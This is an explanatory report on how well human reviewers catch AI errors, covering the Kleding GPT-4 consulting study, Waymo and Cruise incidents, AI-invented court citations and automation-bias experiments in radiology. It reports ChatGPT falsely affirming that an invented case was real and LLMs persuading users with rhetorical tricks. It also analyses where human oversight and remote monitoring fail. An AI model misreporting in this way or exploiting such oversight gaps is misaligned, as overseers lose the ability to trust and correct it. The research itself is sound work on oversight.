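A model is sometimes right to stand by its answer, because one that gave way whenever a user objected would abandon right answers too. A reviewer needs a model that defends right answers more firmly than wrong ones. The Kleding logs are poor evidence of whether GPT-4 does this, because the researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong.

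Most consultants may never have questioned the answer. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, says the study had 244 consultants, the same number that had GPT-4 for the Kleding case. If the 72 consultants were the only ones who tried to check its answer, about 70% did not try. Walsh also reports a total of 4,339 prompts, which probably covers all 244 consultants, at about 18 each, because the 72 alone would have had to write about 60 each in about half an hour.

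Consultants decided for themselves whether to question GPT-4, so the logs can't show how many changed their minds because of its replies. Those who questioned it may have been more suspicious, or better at the task, from the start.

How someone questions a model probably matters. When Jo asked Claude how the car would get washed if its owner walked, she brought up the fact Claude had overlooked, and Claude nearly always corrected itself. A consultant who asks GPT-4 why it chose a brand doesn't bring up any specific fact. Quoting the relevant passage from the interviews might have worked better, but a consultant who has found that passage has little need for GPT-4 to confirm what it means. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also much newer than GPT-4, so the comparison can't show how much the wording of the question helped.

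Walsh reports several remedies the researchers suggest. Companies could teach employees to recognise these tactics, have them check facts outside the chat, tell the model to answer in a neutral, academic style, and have a second AI system criticise the first one's output. Checking facts outside the chat is the most promising remedy for a case like Kleding, where the consultant already has a document containing the correction. A second AI system could miss the same detail in the interviews, since different models make many of the same errors.

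The logs support the claim that questioning a model inside the same conversation is a weak way to check it. Lifshitz's broader conclusion, that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", goes too far, because about two-thirds of the consultants with GPT-4 still chose the right brand.

### One case, built to defeat GPT-4

Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that testing only one task outside the frontier is a limitation. Because they kept revising the case until GPT-4 failed, the fall of 19 percentage points shows how much harm a convincing wrong answer can do, but not how often consultants get such answers in their daily work. The plan they publicly registered before the experiment didn't mention the jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail, so readers can't check how many other cases they might have considered.

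The researchers and BCG decided which brand was right, and BCG consultants marked each note against that decision. Nearly 85% of the consultants without AI reached the same answer independently, which suggests that it was sound. GPT-4, when used to grade the notes, agreed with the human markers more than 97% of the time, but this shows only that the markers could tell which brand each note recommended. Real clients' problems often have no single right answer, which makes it hard to measure whether AI made the advice worse.

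More experienced managers might have resisted GPT-4 better, or they might have been further from the details and noticed less. Nobody seems to have repeated the Kleding case with other professionals or a newer model. Related studies reviewed by Dell'Acqua and colleagues differ on who benefits from AI. In one, the weakest students improved enormously on law exams while stronger ones did worse. In another, strong small-business owners in Kenya profited from AI advice while weak ones lost by following it. The Kenyan result fits the idea that people need some skill to recognise bad advice, but the law exam result counts against it.

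Today's best models would probably solve the Kleding case. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect individual tasks to move inside the frontier as new models come out. The case took consultants less than 40 minutes, and OpenAI's agents now complete many research tasks that would take a person several hours. But a firm that saw a new model solve the case would learn little about how it would do on the next one, where the crucial detail might be in a phone call that nobody wrote down.

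### Uneven ability in late 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI applied the same term to its own work in *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", which measures how well AI agents do the tasks that the company's researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), from August to mid-October agents succeeded without human help an estimated 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, the long computations in which a model learns, but only 25% of the time when writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

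The agents improved quickly over the year:

| Time a person would need | Completed without human help in March | In October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they learned to keep unsuitable tasks for themselves, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. The gap between 79% and 25% might also be different if researchers handed over every task of each kind.

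These figures show that ability is still uneven, but not necessarily that it is jagged in the original sense, which means uneven across tasks that seem about equally hard to people. Watching a training run for problems may be easier than writing code for a large system, for a person as well as an agent. A better test would compare success rates on tasks that researchers rated equally difficult beforehand.

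Human review is much easier to justify at these error rates than at the 1% in the earlier examples. Suppose that every task an agent fails to complete alone would produce a wrong result without review, and that a wrong correction does as much harm as a wrong result. For monitoring, a reviewer then does more good than harm if they are more than about four times as likely to correct a wrong result as to spoil a right one. For serving code, a reviewer could be nearly three times as likely to spoil a right result as to correct a wrong one and still do more good than harm. Neither figure counts the time spent on review.

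OpenAI's researchers often step in before an agent's work is finished. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the cases where agents worked for four to eight hours and succeeded. Someone who steps in halfway can correct a wrong assumption before the agent builds hours of work on it, whereas a final reviewer sees only the finished result. But the opportunity to step in isn't enough, since the Kleding consultants could also have corrected GPT-4 at any point.

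Success rates don't show how easily people notice the failures. Code that runs but gives slightly wrong results is harder to catch than code that crashes at once, and is more like GPT-4's advice on Kleding. A company could measure how noticeable failures are by having its researchers record whether they discovered each one from an error message, by reading the work, or only after someone had used it.

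## Driverless cars: fewer crashes, strange mistakes

A person can interrupt an AI agent that works for hours, but has no time to review a driverless car's decision to brake. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with no one at the wheel in 15 US metropolitan areas. By Waymo's own analysis, its taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Yet they have driven between the cones of closed freeway lanes and past school buses that were picking up children.

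### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo publishes its crash record online. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares them with people driving the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Vehicles in crashes, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
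| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's researchers calculate the human rate for injury crashes in four steps:

1. They take police crash records and estimates of miles driven for passenger vehicles in the places where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
2. They count the vehicles in crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. This matches the way they count Waymo's own cars.
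3. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.
4. They add an estimate for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

Without the fourth step, the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. The figures for airbags and serious injuries don't include such a correction.

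The human drivers include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so the comparison doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day. Nearly half of Waymo's advantage in injury crashes comes from collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where it had 15 crashes, compared with 404 expected at the human rate.

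An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, though by a smaller margin. They had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, Texas, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but the two studies cover different years and kinds of crash.

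### Past the school bus

Crash statistics leave out mistakes in which the car hits nothing. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars that had slowed or stopped for a school bus drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. A driver should wait until the bus turns off its lights, because children may be crossing.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then wrongly identified themselves as blocking the school bus and drove on to clear the road for it.

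Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, and no collisions. It updated the software in November and filed a recall covering 3,067 cars in December. (A recall here is a formal admission of a safety defect. Waymo owns all its cars and can usually fix them remotely.)

NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The inquiry is not a finding of fault, and the blog Bot Mutiny reported that Waymo says its cars have had no school-bus citations since March.

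People pass stopped school buses too. In one Austin incident in January 2026, a Waymo car and five other vehicles passed the same bus. The violation is therefore quite humanlike, but the reason for it is strange, since few drivers would pass a school bus out of consideration for the bus.

### Closed lanes, hand signals and floodwater

It is harder to imagine a competent driver making Waymo's freeway mistakes. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and into planned roadworks, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. An ordinary driver would have taken another ramp or stayed on the open side of the cones. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the roadworks, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

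Waymo took its cars off freeways, updated the software and began sending them back on 25 June. It counted eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November, highway patrol cars in San Francisco were deliberately holding back traffic, and a Waymo car pulled onto the shoulder to pass them when most drivers would have stayed behind.

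California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called them an "imminent hazard" to road workers, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. It reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents. Later in November it recalled 4,488 cars, though it did not yet have a lasting fix.

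A second recall the same day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo car had been following an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A human driver who briefly lost sight of an officer would still know the officer was there. Waymo finished updating the software to address this on 6 November.

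On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. It should have stopped or turned round, although people also drive into floodwater. The car behaved like the language models that pointed out why a task was impossible and then planned it anyway. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars and is keeping them away from fast roads when flooding is likely until it has a permanent fix.

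### The Cruise dragging

The most harmful strange mistake in these cases was made by a driverless taxi from another company, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her too, which Cruise described as unavoidable. The taxi then stopped, but drove forward again for about 20 feet with her underneath. She was severely injured.

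The taxi moved because its software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side collision. It should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was, but instead it pulled over to the kerb, as it was programmed to do after a side collision. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor knock, since a stationary car in a traffic lane is dangerous.

The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what the sensors recorded. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the taxi had detected the first car hitting the woman. She then fell out of view of its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* reports that a side camera still showed her feet and lower legs until the taxi's final stop. The software detected the legs briefly but never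 classified or tracked them. It also failed to recognize that the taxi was already in the lane beside the kerb, because it had miscalculated the taxi's position.

The taxi therefore had several pieces of information that should have kept it still, much as the image models had data showing the puma's fifth leg but answered "four". Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have known there had been some kind of impact. Such a driver would have had good reason to get out and look before moving the car.

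### What remote staff can do

Cruise had people watching its cars around the clock from a control room in Arizona. They received a three-second video of the crash, but by the time it arrived, the taxi had already mislabelled the collision and begun to pull over, according to Fortune (2024).

Even an instant connection would have left the agents very little time. The taxi reached 7.7 mph while dragging the woman. A car covers 20 feet in 1.8 seconds at that speed, or in about 3.5 seconds if it accelerates steadily to that speed from a standstill. An agent who started the three-second clip just as the taxi began to move would have had half a second left to understand it and stop the car. On a freeway, a car at 65 mph travels about 286 feet during a clip of that length.

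Driverless-car companies don't rely on remote staff to prevent crashes. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice while the car continues to drive itself. For example, a car that can't identify an obstruction might stop and request permission to go round it. This works only if the decision can wait and the software detects that it needs help, so a car that fails to recognise roadworks wouldn't request help with them.

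Remote staff can also give the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

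In effect, the agent wrongly overrode the car, even though people usually do well on simple questions about a picture like this one. The preliminary report doesn't explain the mistake, which could have come from a poor view, haste or fading attention.

Waymo could make such a mistake less harmful by requiring a second agent to agree before a car that has stopped for what may be a school bus drives on. One agent's confirmation that it is a school bus could still be enough to keep the car stopped. A car that leaves too early could hit a child, whereas one that waits unnecessarily delays some traffic. The second agent would help less if both had the same poor view.

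In a sudden emergency, remote staff can only deal with the aftermath. Eleven days after the Austin incident, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit the child, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent then called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

People on the street sometimes intervene sooner. Highway patrol officers in San Francisco blocked the shoulder when the Waymo car tried to pass them. Passengers may also notice trouble. The Washington Times (2026) reported that one passenger said a Waymo car "started freaking out" as lanes merged during the May lane closures.

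### Catching the second mistake

A fleet that runs the same software repeats its mistakes, which makes them easier to find. Nobody could have prevented the first case of a Waymo car driving away from a school bus too soon, but people had a chance to prevent the next. Earlier in 2026, Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, a fault that appears once in a million miles would appear about four times a week. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter it about once every 83 years.

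A correction can also reach every car. When a driver gets a ticket for passing a school bus, other drivers learn very little from it, but one software update changed how 3,067 cars behaved.

Some corrections take longer than others. On the day that one of its cars entered floodwater, Waymo restricted where they could drive. Changing how the cars behaved around school buses took longer. The first known incident was on 22 September 2025, and the update began to reach cars 44 days later and reached the last one after 56 days. All 12 citations came during that time. Waymo's corrections for school buses and roadworks only partly fixed those problems, so a company still has to check that a mistake has stopped after it updates its software.

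Restrictions may therefore be the better first response, even when they seem excessive. Texas authorities had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Waymo declined because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A suspension would probably have prevented the January incident in Austin.

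Outsiders found some of these mistakes too. Waymo's own monitoring detected the September incident, but NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025 because of media reports. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing them, and the school district reported what the cameras recorded.

Checking after a crash depends on the company telling regulators what happened. Fortune (2024) reported that in some of its early communication about the October 2023 crash, Cruise said the taxi had stopped after hitting the woman but left out that it had dragged her. Cruise played or tried to play the full video in meetings with officials. But transmission problems kept some of them from seeing the dragging, and Cruise's staff didn't mention it, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. The law firm that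 investigated for Cruise found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead officials. Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles in November 2023.

Under new California rules, police can cite driverless cars, and emergency officials can tell a company to clear its whole fleet from an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Two minutes is far too slow to prevent a collision, but such an order could keep the rest of the fleet away from a fire after one car has driven towards it.

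### Should only total injuries count?

One view is that the total number of injuries should decide whether driverless cars stay on the road, because an injury is equally bad whether its cause is familiar or bizarre. If Waymo's comparison is right and average drivers would otherwise drive the same miles, taking its cars off the road would cause about 12 more injury crashes a week. Most of Waymo's strange mistakes have hurt nobody, and if they start to cause crashes, those crashes will count toward the total.

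Waymo also pointed out in its school-bus recall that the cars' systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working as they passed the buses. That may make a Waymo car less dangerous than a distracted driver passing a bus. But the Santa Monica crash shows the limit of this defence, since a child can also run out from behind a bus.

The opposing view is that errors no human driver would make deserve separate treatment, partly because they can recur in every car. Human drivers make mistakes at different times and places, whereas one road closure can catch several Waymo cars on the same day, as it did in Phoenix and the Bay Area. Even if the average number of injuries is the same, a shared fault makes a day with many injuries more likely.

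Waymo also accumulated its 271 million miles over many software versions, and the school-bus fault arrived with a single release. If a certain kind of disaster has never happened in those miles, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 90 million miles, or one every five months at 4 million miles a week. A new release that has been on the road for five weeks has driven only about 20 million miles. Even with no disasters in that time, the rate could be as high as one every 12 days. A car driving through roadworks is a warning that can come before a worker is killed.

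Strange mistakes also matter because they can damage trust. People working behind traffic cones rely on drivers to stay on the other side, and they can't plan for a car that might not. If strange mistakes led the public to reject a safer service, more people would be injured, so even someone who cares only about injuries should care about trust. The Cruise case is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the company damaged trust partly by failing to tell officials about the dragging.

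Total injuries are a good way to decide whether the cars should be on the road at all, and on city streets the evidence favours Waymo. They are less useful for deciding whether its cars should drive past roadworks or school buses, where a restriction can remove a specific danger and leave most of the service running. California's freeway bar is such a restriction, and it doesn't conflict with the 82% figure because the human benchmark leaves out freeways. The bar could still increase risk if trips that would have used a freeway move to city streets with more intersections and pedestrians, so the state should compare crashes on those trips before deciding how long to keep it.

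## Invented court citations and planted medical errors: which mistakes reviewers catch

Unlike the remote staff of a driverless car, lawyers and doctors usually have time to check an AI system's work before anyone acts on it. Yet people have submitted material invented by AI to courts in more than 2,300 cases, over 800 of which involved licensed lawyers. In medicine, researchers have planted wrong advice to measure how often doctors follow it.

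### Invented cases in court

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, alleging that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. In March 2023 his lawyers answered with a brief that cited earlier court decisions that supported his case, several of which did not exist. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had got them from ChatGPT, and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, had signed the brief without looking them up.

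Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find the cases. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, and they filed text that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, was real, and it had answered yes. Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

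The copies were far easier to recognize as fake than the citations in the brief. Castel called the legal analysis in the Varghese opinion gibberish, and the opinion's account of the plaintiff's bankruptcy contradicted itself. The brief gave only the case's name, a reference and a sentence about what the court had supposedly decided, just as it might for a real case.

Public prosecutors made a similar mistake in the High Court case *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (2026). Two people were appealing in London against extradition to Romania, and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) was opposing them on behalf of the Romanian courts. In June 2025 the CPS filed a document citing two cases that don't exist. The Law Gazette reported that the CPS had cited them to show that courts still followed the reasoning of a 2008 House of Lords decision. The AI Incident Database, a public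 catalogue of AI failures, lists generative AI as the likely source of the false citations and notes that the CPS blamed inadequate checking by a reviewing lawyer.

After that lawyer missed the two invented cases, junior counsel copied them into a later document, and the court overlooked them when deciding whether the appeals could go ahead, according to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*. Junior counsel eventually questioned the cases within the prosecution team, shortly before the appellants' side also questioned them. The prosecution left them out of its written argument for the February 2026 hearing without explaining why, and admitted the error in a letter in March. The court dismissed the appeals and said that the invented cases had made no difference.

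In both cases the other side had a good reason to look up the citations, but scientific papers have no such opponent. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that AI had invented 146,932 of the references from 2025. Checks by preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has kept a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI since April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, most involving people who represented themselves. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models, and thinks there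 aren't that many cases, all things considered. The database includes only inventions that a court noticed, so it can't show what share reviewers catch.

### Absurd only after a search

An invented case is entirely wrong, and anyone who searches for it will find that it doesn't exist. But it looks plausible, and nobody can recognise the error just by reading the brief. A reviewer who vetoed only obvious nonsense would therefore have approved both the Mata brief and the CPS document.

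Anyone who does search can find this kind of mistake easily. Free Law Project, the charity that Hicks writes for, offers software that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. Its accuracy doesn't drop over a long list of citations. A person then has to check only the flagged ones, some of which will be real cases missing from the collection.

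Other legal mistakes need a different check. The table adapts one by Hicks and adds a case in which ChatGPT invented police testimony, reported in The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

| Mistake in a brief | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| A case that doesn't exist | An automatic search |
| A real case that a court has since overturned | A service that tracks later rulings |
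| Testimony that no witness gave | The record of the trial |
| A real case that doesn't support the point | Reading the case carefully |
| A needless concession to the other side | A lawyer who knows the client and the dispute |

The last two are the hardest to find, and better models still make them. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. If invented cases keep getting rarer, a larger share of the remaining mistakes will be of these two kinds, and a search for missing citations won't catch them.

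### Wrong advice for radiologists

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems, give better evidence of how well people judge AI output when they examine the evidence than lawyers who never looked up a case. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each mammogram they saw a suggested category, presented as coming from a new AI system. The researchers had chosen these suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

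| Radiologists | Right when the advice was right | Right when the advice was wrong | Overall on the last 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column combines the two before it, assuming that the first of these applies to the 28 mammograms with correct advice. The supposed AI was right on 70% of the 40 mammograms. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, and only slightly. The others would have scored higher by copying every suggestion.

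The inexperienced radiologists caught about 20% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrode about 20% of its correct readings. The very experienced radiologists caught about 46% and wrongly overrode about 18%. If all errors do equal harm, review by the very experienced group reduces harm only when the AI errs on more than 28% of cases, compared with 51% for the inexperienced group.

These errors were plausible. A wrong category looks as sensible as a right one until someone reads the image, and even with correct advice the radiologists disagreed with the reference answer about a fifth of the time. But the radiologists had the image in front of them, and reading it was their job. An AI's answer may influence how reviewers interpret evidence even when they can examine it themselves.

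Nobody in the experiment read the mammograms without advice, so the gap between the columns reflects both the harm of bad advice and the benefit of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls the study the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but cautions against applying its figures directly to practice. The review also points out that the readers were responding to a simulated system. A product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms would probably lose their trust within weeks.

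### Wrong advice from a chatbot

Unlike a BI-RADS category, which is a single number, a chatbot's diagnosis comes with reasons. In Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, then a widely used model, along with their usual reference works. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

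Physicians earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, listing the findings for and against each one, and choosing sensible next steps, according to the registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025). The group given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

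The registered plan was to compare the groups across all the cases, and half of the advice to the second group was sound. If that group also got 90.5% right on the three cases with sound advice, it got only about 62% right on the three with errors. That is better than any group of radiologists did against wrong advice, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. Consulting the chatbot was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did so, so some physicians may have avoided a planted error by not reading it.

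NEJM Clinician describes the planted errors as deliberate and clinically significant, and the danger as plausible-sounding mistakes from a fluent system. The trial shows that physicians with 20 hours of training were still quite vulnerable to such errors. The consultants had the same trouble, losing much of their advantage when GPT-4 gave them a persuasive wrong answer. The trial doesn't show that the training was useless, because every participant had it. It also doesn't show how the physicians would have treated a recommendation that made no medical sense.

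### Which errors people reject

Medical experiments rarely compare ridiculous errors with subtle ones, but some distinguish missed findings from false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues, which used the real mistakes of a commercial AI product that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Ten readers judged 60 cases without the AI, and again six weeks later with it. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of these cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

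When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked slightly less closely at those images. But when the AI raised a false alarm, the share of healthy women the readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. In one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the AI, but only two did so after the AI marked three areas with scores of 35% or less. A low score may reassure readers even when the AI presents it as a warning.

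Both changes would follow if the readers simply called back fewer women when they had the AI. All the readers also worked without the AI first, so practice may explain part of the difference. Even so, the result is a bad sign for relying on reviewers to find what an AI has left out. Readers can check a spot the AI has wrongly flagged, but they get no such prompt when it misses a cancer.

False alarms can mislead people too, especially beginners. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans. The AI flagged some harmless variations in the arteries that resemble aneurysms, which are bulges that can burst. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with these false findings as unremarkable when working alone, but only 23% when using the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without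 the AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, but the effect of experience matches that in Dratsch and colleagues' study.

Doctors seem to be better at catching errors in some simple outputs. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of cases in which computers wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from heart tracings. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases and presumably rejected it in the rest. In a tenth of cases, the mistake led to unnecessary drugs. A doctor can check a heart rhythm on the tracing quite quickly, which may be why the catch rate was so much higher than for mammograms.

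In a more direct test of how visible an error is, Larissa Braz and colleagues asked 146 developers in 2021 to review code containing a security hole. The developers found it more often when the code made the possible attack visible. Many who had missed it found it after the researchers warned them that it was there, but a considerable number still couldn't. Reminders can help only reviewers who, like those who found it after the warning, had failed to look for the problem. The rest probably lacked the knowledge to see it.

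People can miss even a gross error when they are looking for something else. In a 2013 study, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of a typical nodule, into a lung scan. Of 24 radiologists searching for nodules, 20 failed to report the gorilla, and 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. Anyone asked whether the scan contained something absurd would surely have seen it. A reviewer hired to catch nonsense therefore needs to be told explicitly to look for it, because checking the usual details doesn't automatically include that.

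### When errors become rare

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong in a quarter to half of cases. Good systems err much less often, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with a task resembling airport baggage screening. Volunteers searched for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

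The last two columns show what would happen if an AI erred as often as the tools appeared and a reviewer missed its errors at the same rates.

| Images with a target | Targets missed | Errors caught per 10,000 answers | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 4,650 | 350 |
| 10% | 16% | 840 | 160 |
| 1% | 30% | 70 | 30 |

As the AI improves, the reviewer becomes less likely to notice each remaining error. The final output still gets better, with 30 errors left instead of 160. But a tenfold improvement in the AI reduces missed errors only about fivefold, and the reviewer catches a twelfth as many errors for the same effort. An organisation that assumed a fixed catch rate of 84% would expect 16 errors to remain at the 1% level, about half the true number.

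The researchers thought people gave up sooner when targets were rare. After many empty images, the volunteers answered "no target" faster, often before they had searched properly. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in 2007 that some misses happened because people pressed the "no" key by mistake, out of habit. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, the effect of rarity largely disappeared. In the same year, Wolfe and colleagues found the effect again with more realistic baggage images. Misses rose from 20% when half the bags held a weapon to 46% when one in fifty did. False alarms fell, so the volunteers were also demanding stronger evidence before answering yes.

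A reviewer who made the same shift and demanded more evidence would catch fewer of the AI's errors but also spoil fewer of its right answers. If a missed error and a spoiled right answer do equal harm, a reviewer who catches 84% of errors at a 10% error rate can spoil up to 9.3% of the right answers before review does more harm than good. At a 1% error rate and a 70% catch rate, the limit is 0.7%. Review remains worthwhile only if wrong overrides fall more steeply than the catch rate, and the baggage experiments don't show whether a person checking AI answers would become that careful.

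Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a screening clinic's ordinary work over several months, so that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Radiologists who read the same images in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, missed 12%. The laboratory readers also knew they were taking a test, which may have contributed to the difference.

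*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* supports the same conclusion. Radiologists in the study read a set of mammograms with an unusually high share of cancers. They found far more of the cancers than the original screening had, but also raised many more false alarms. AI support then made them more cautious about raising alarms. Their detection rate fell by 7%, the share of healthy women they cleared rose by 28%, and their average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds.

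David Gur and colleagues reported some contrary evidence in 2003. They varied the share of abnormal chest images between 2% and 28%, and this made no significant difference to how well readers told abnormal images from normal ones. Their result is compatible with the others if rarity mainly changes how much evidence people demand before flagging something. But a reviewer who can tell right from wrong will still let errors through if they demand too much evidence.

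Rarity also affects people whose only task is to approve an AI's actions. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which users whose AI agents keep asking for permission stop paying close attention to what they approve. They connect this with the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails. They conclude that overseeing a system gradually makes people worse at overseeing it. The baggage results fit this claim, but they show lapses within a session, and it would take years of follow-up to establish a lasting loss of skill.

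### Remedies for inattention

Because real weapons are rare, airport X-ray software sometimes inserts the image of a weapon into the scan of a passenger's bag, then displays a message that it was a test. Wolfe and colleagues' 2007 experiments support the general idea. Short bursts of practice with frequent weapons and immediate feedback helped volunteers catch more weapons afterwards, when weapons were rare.

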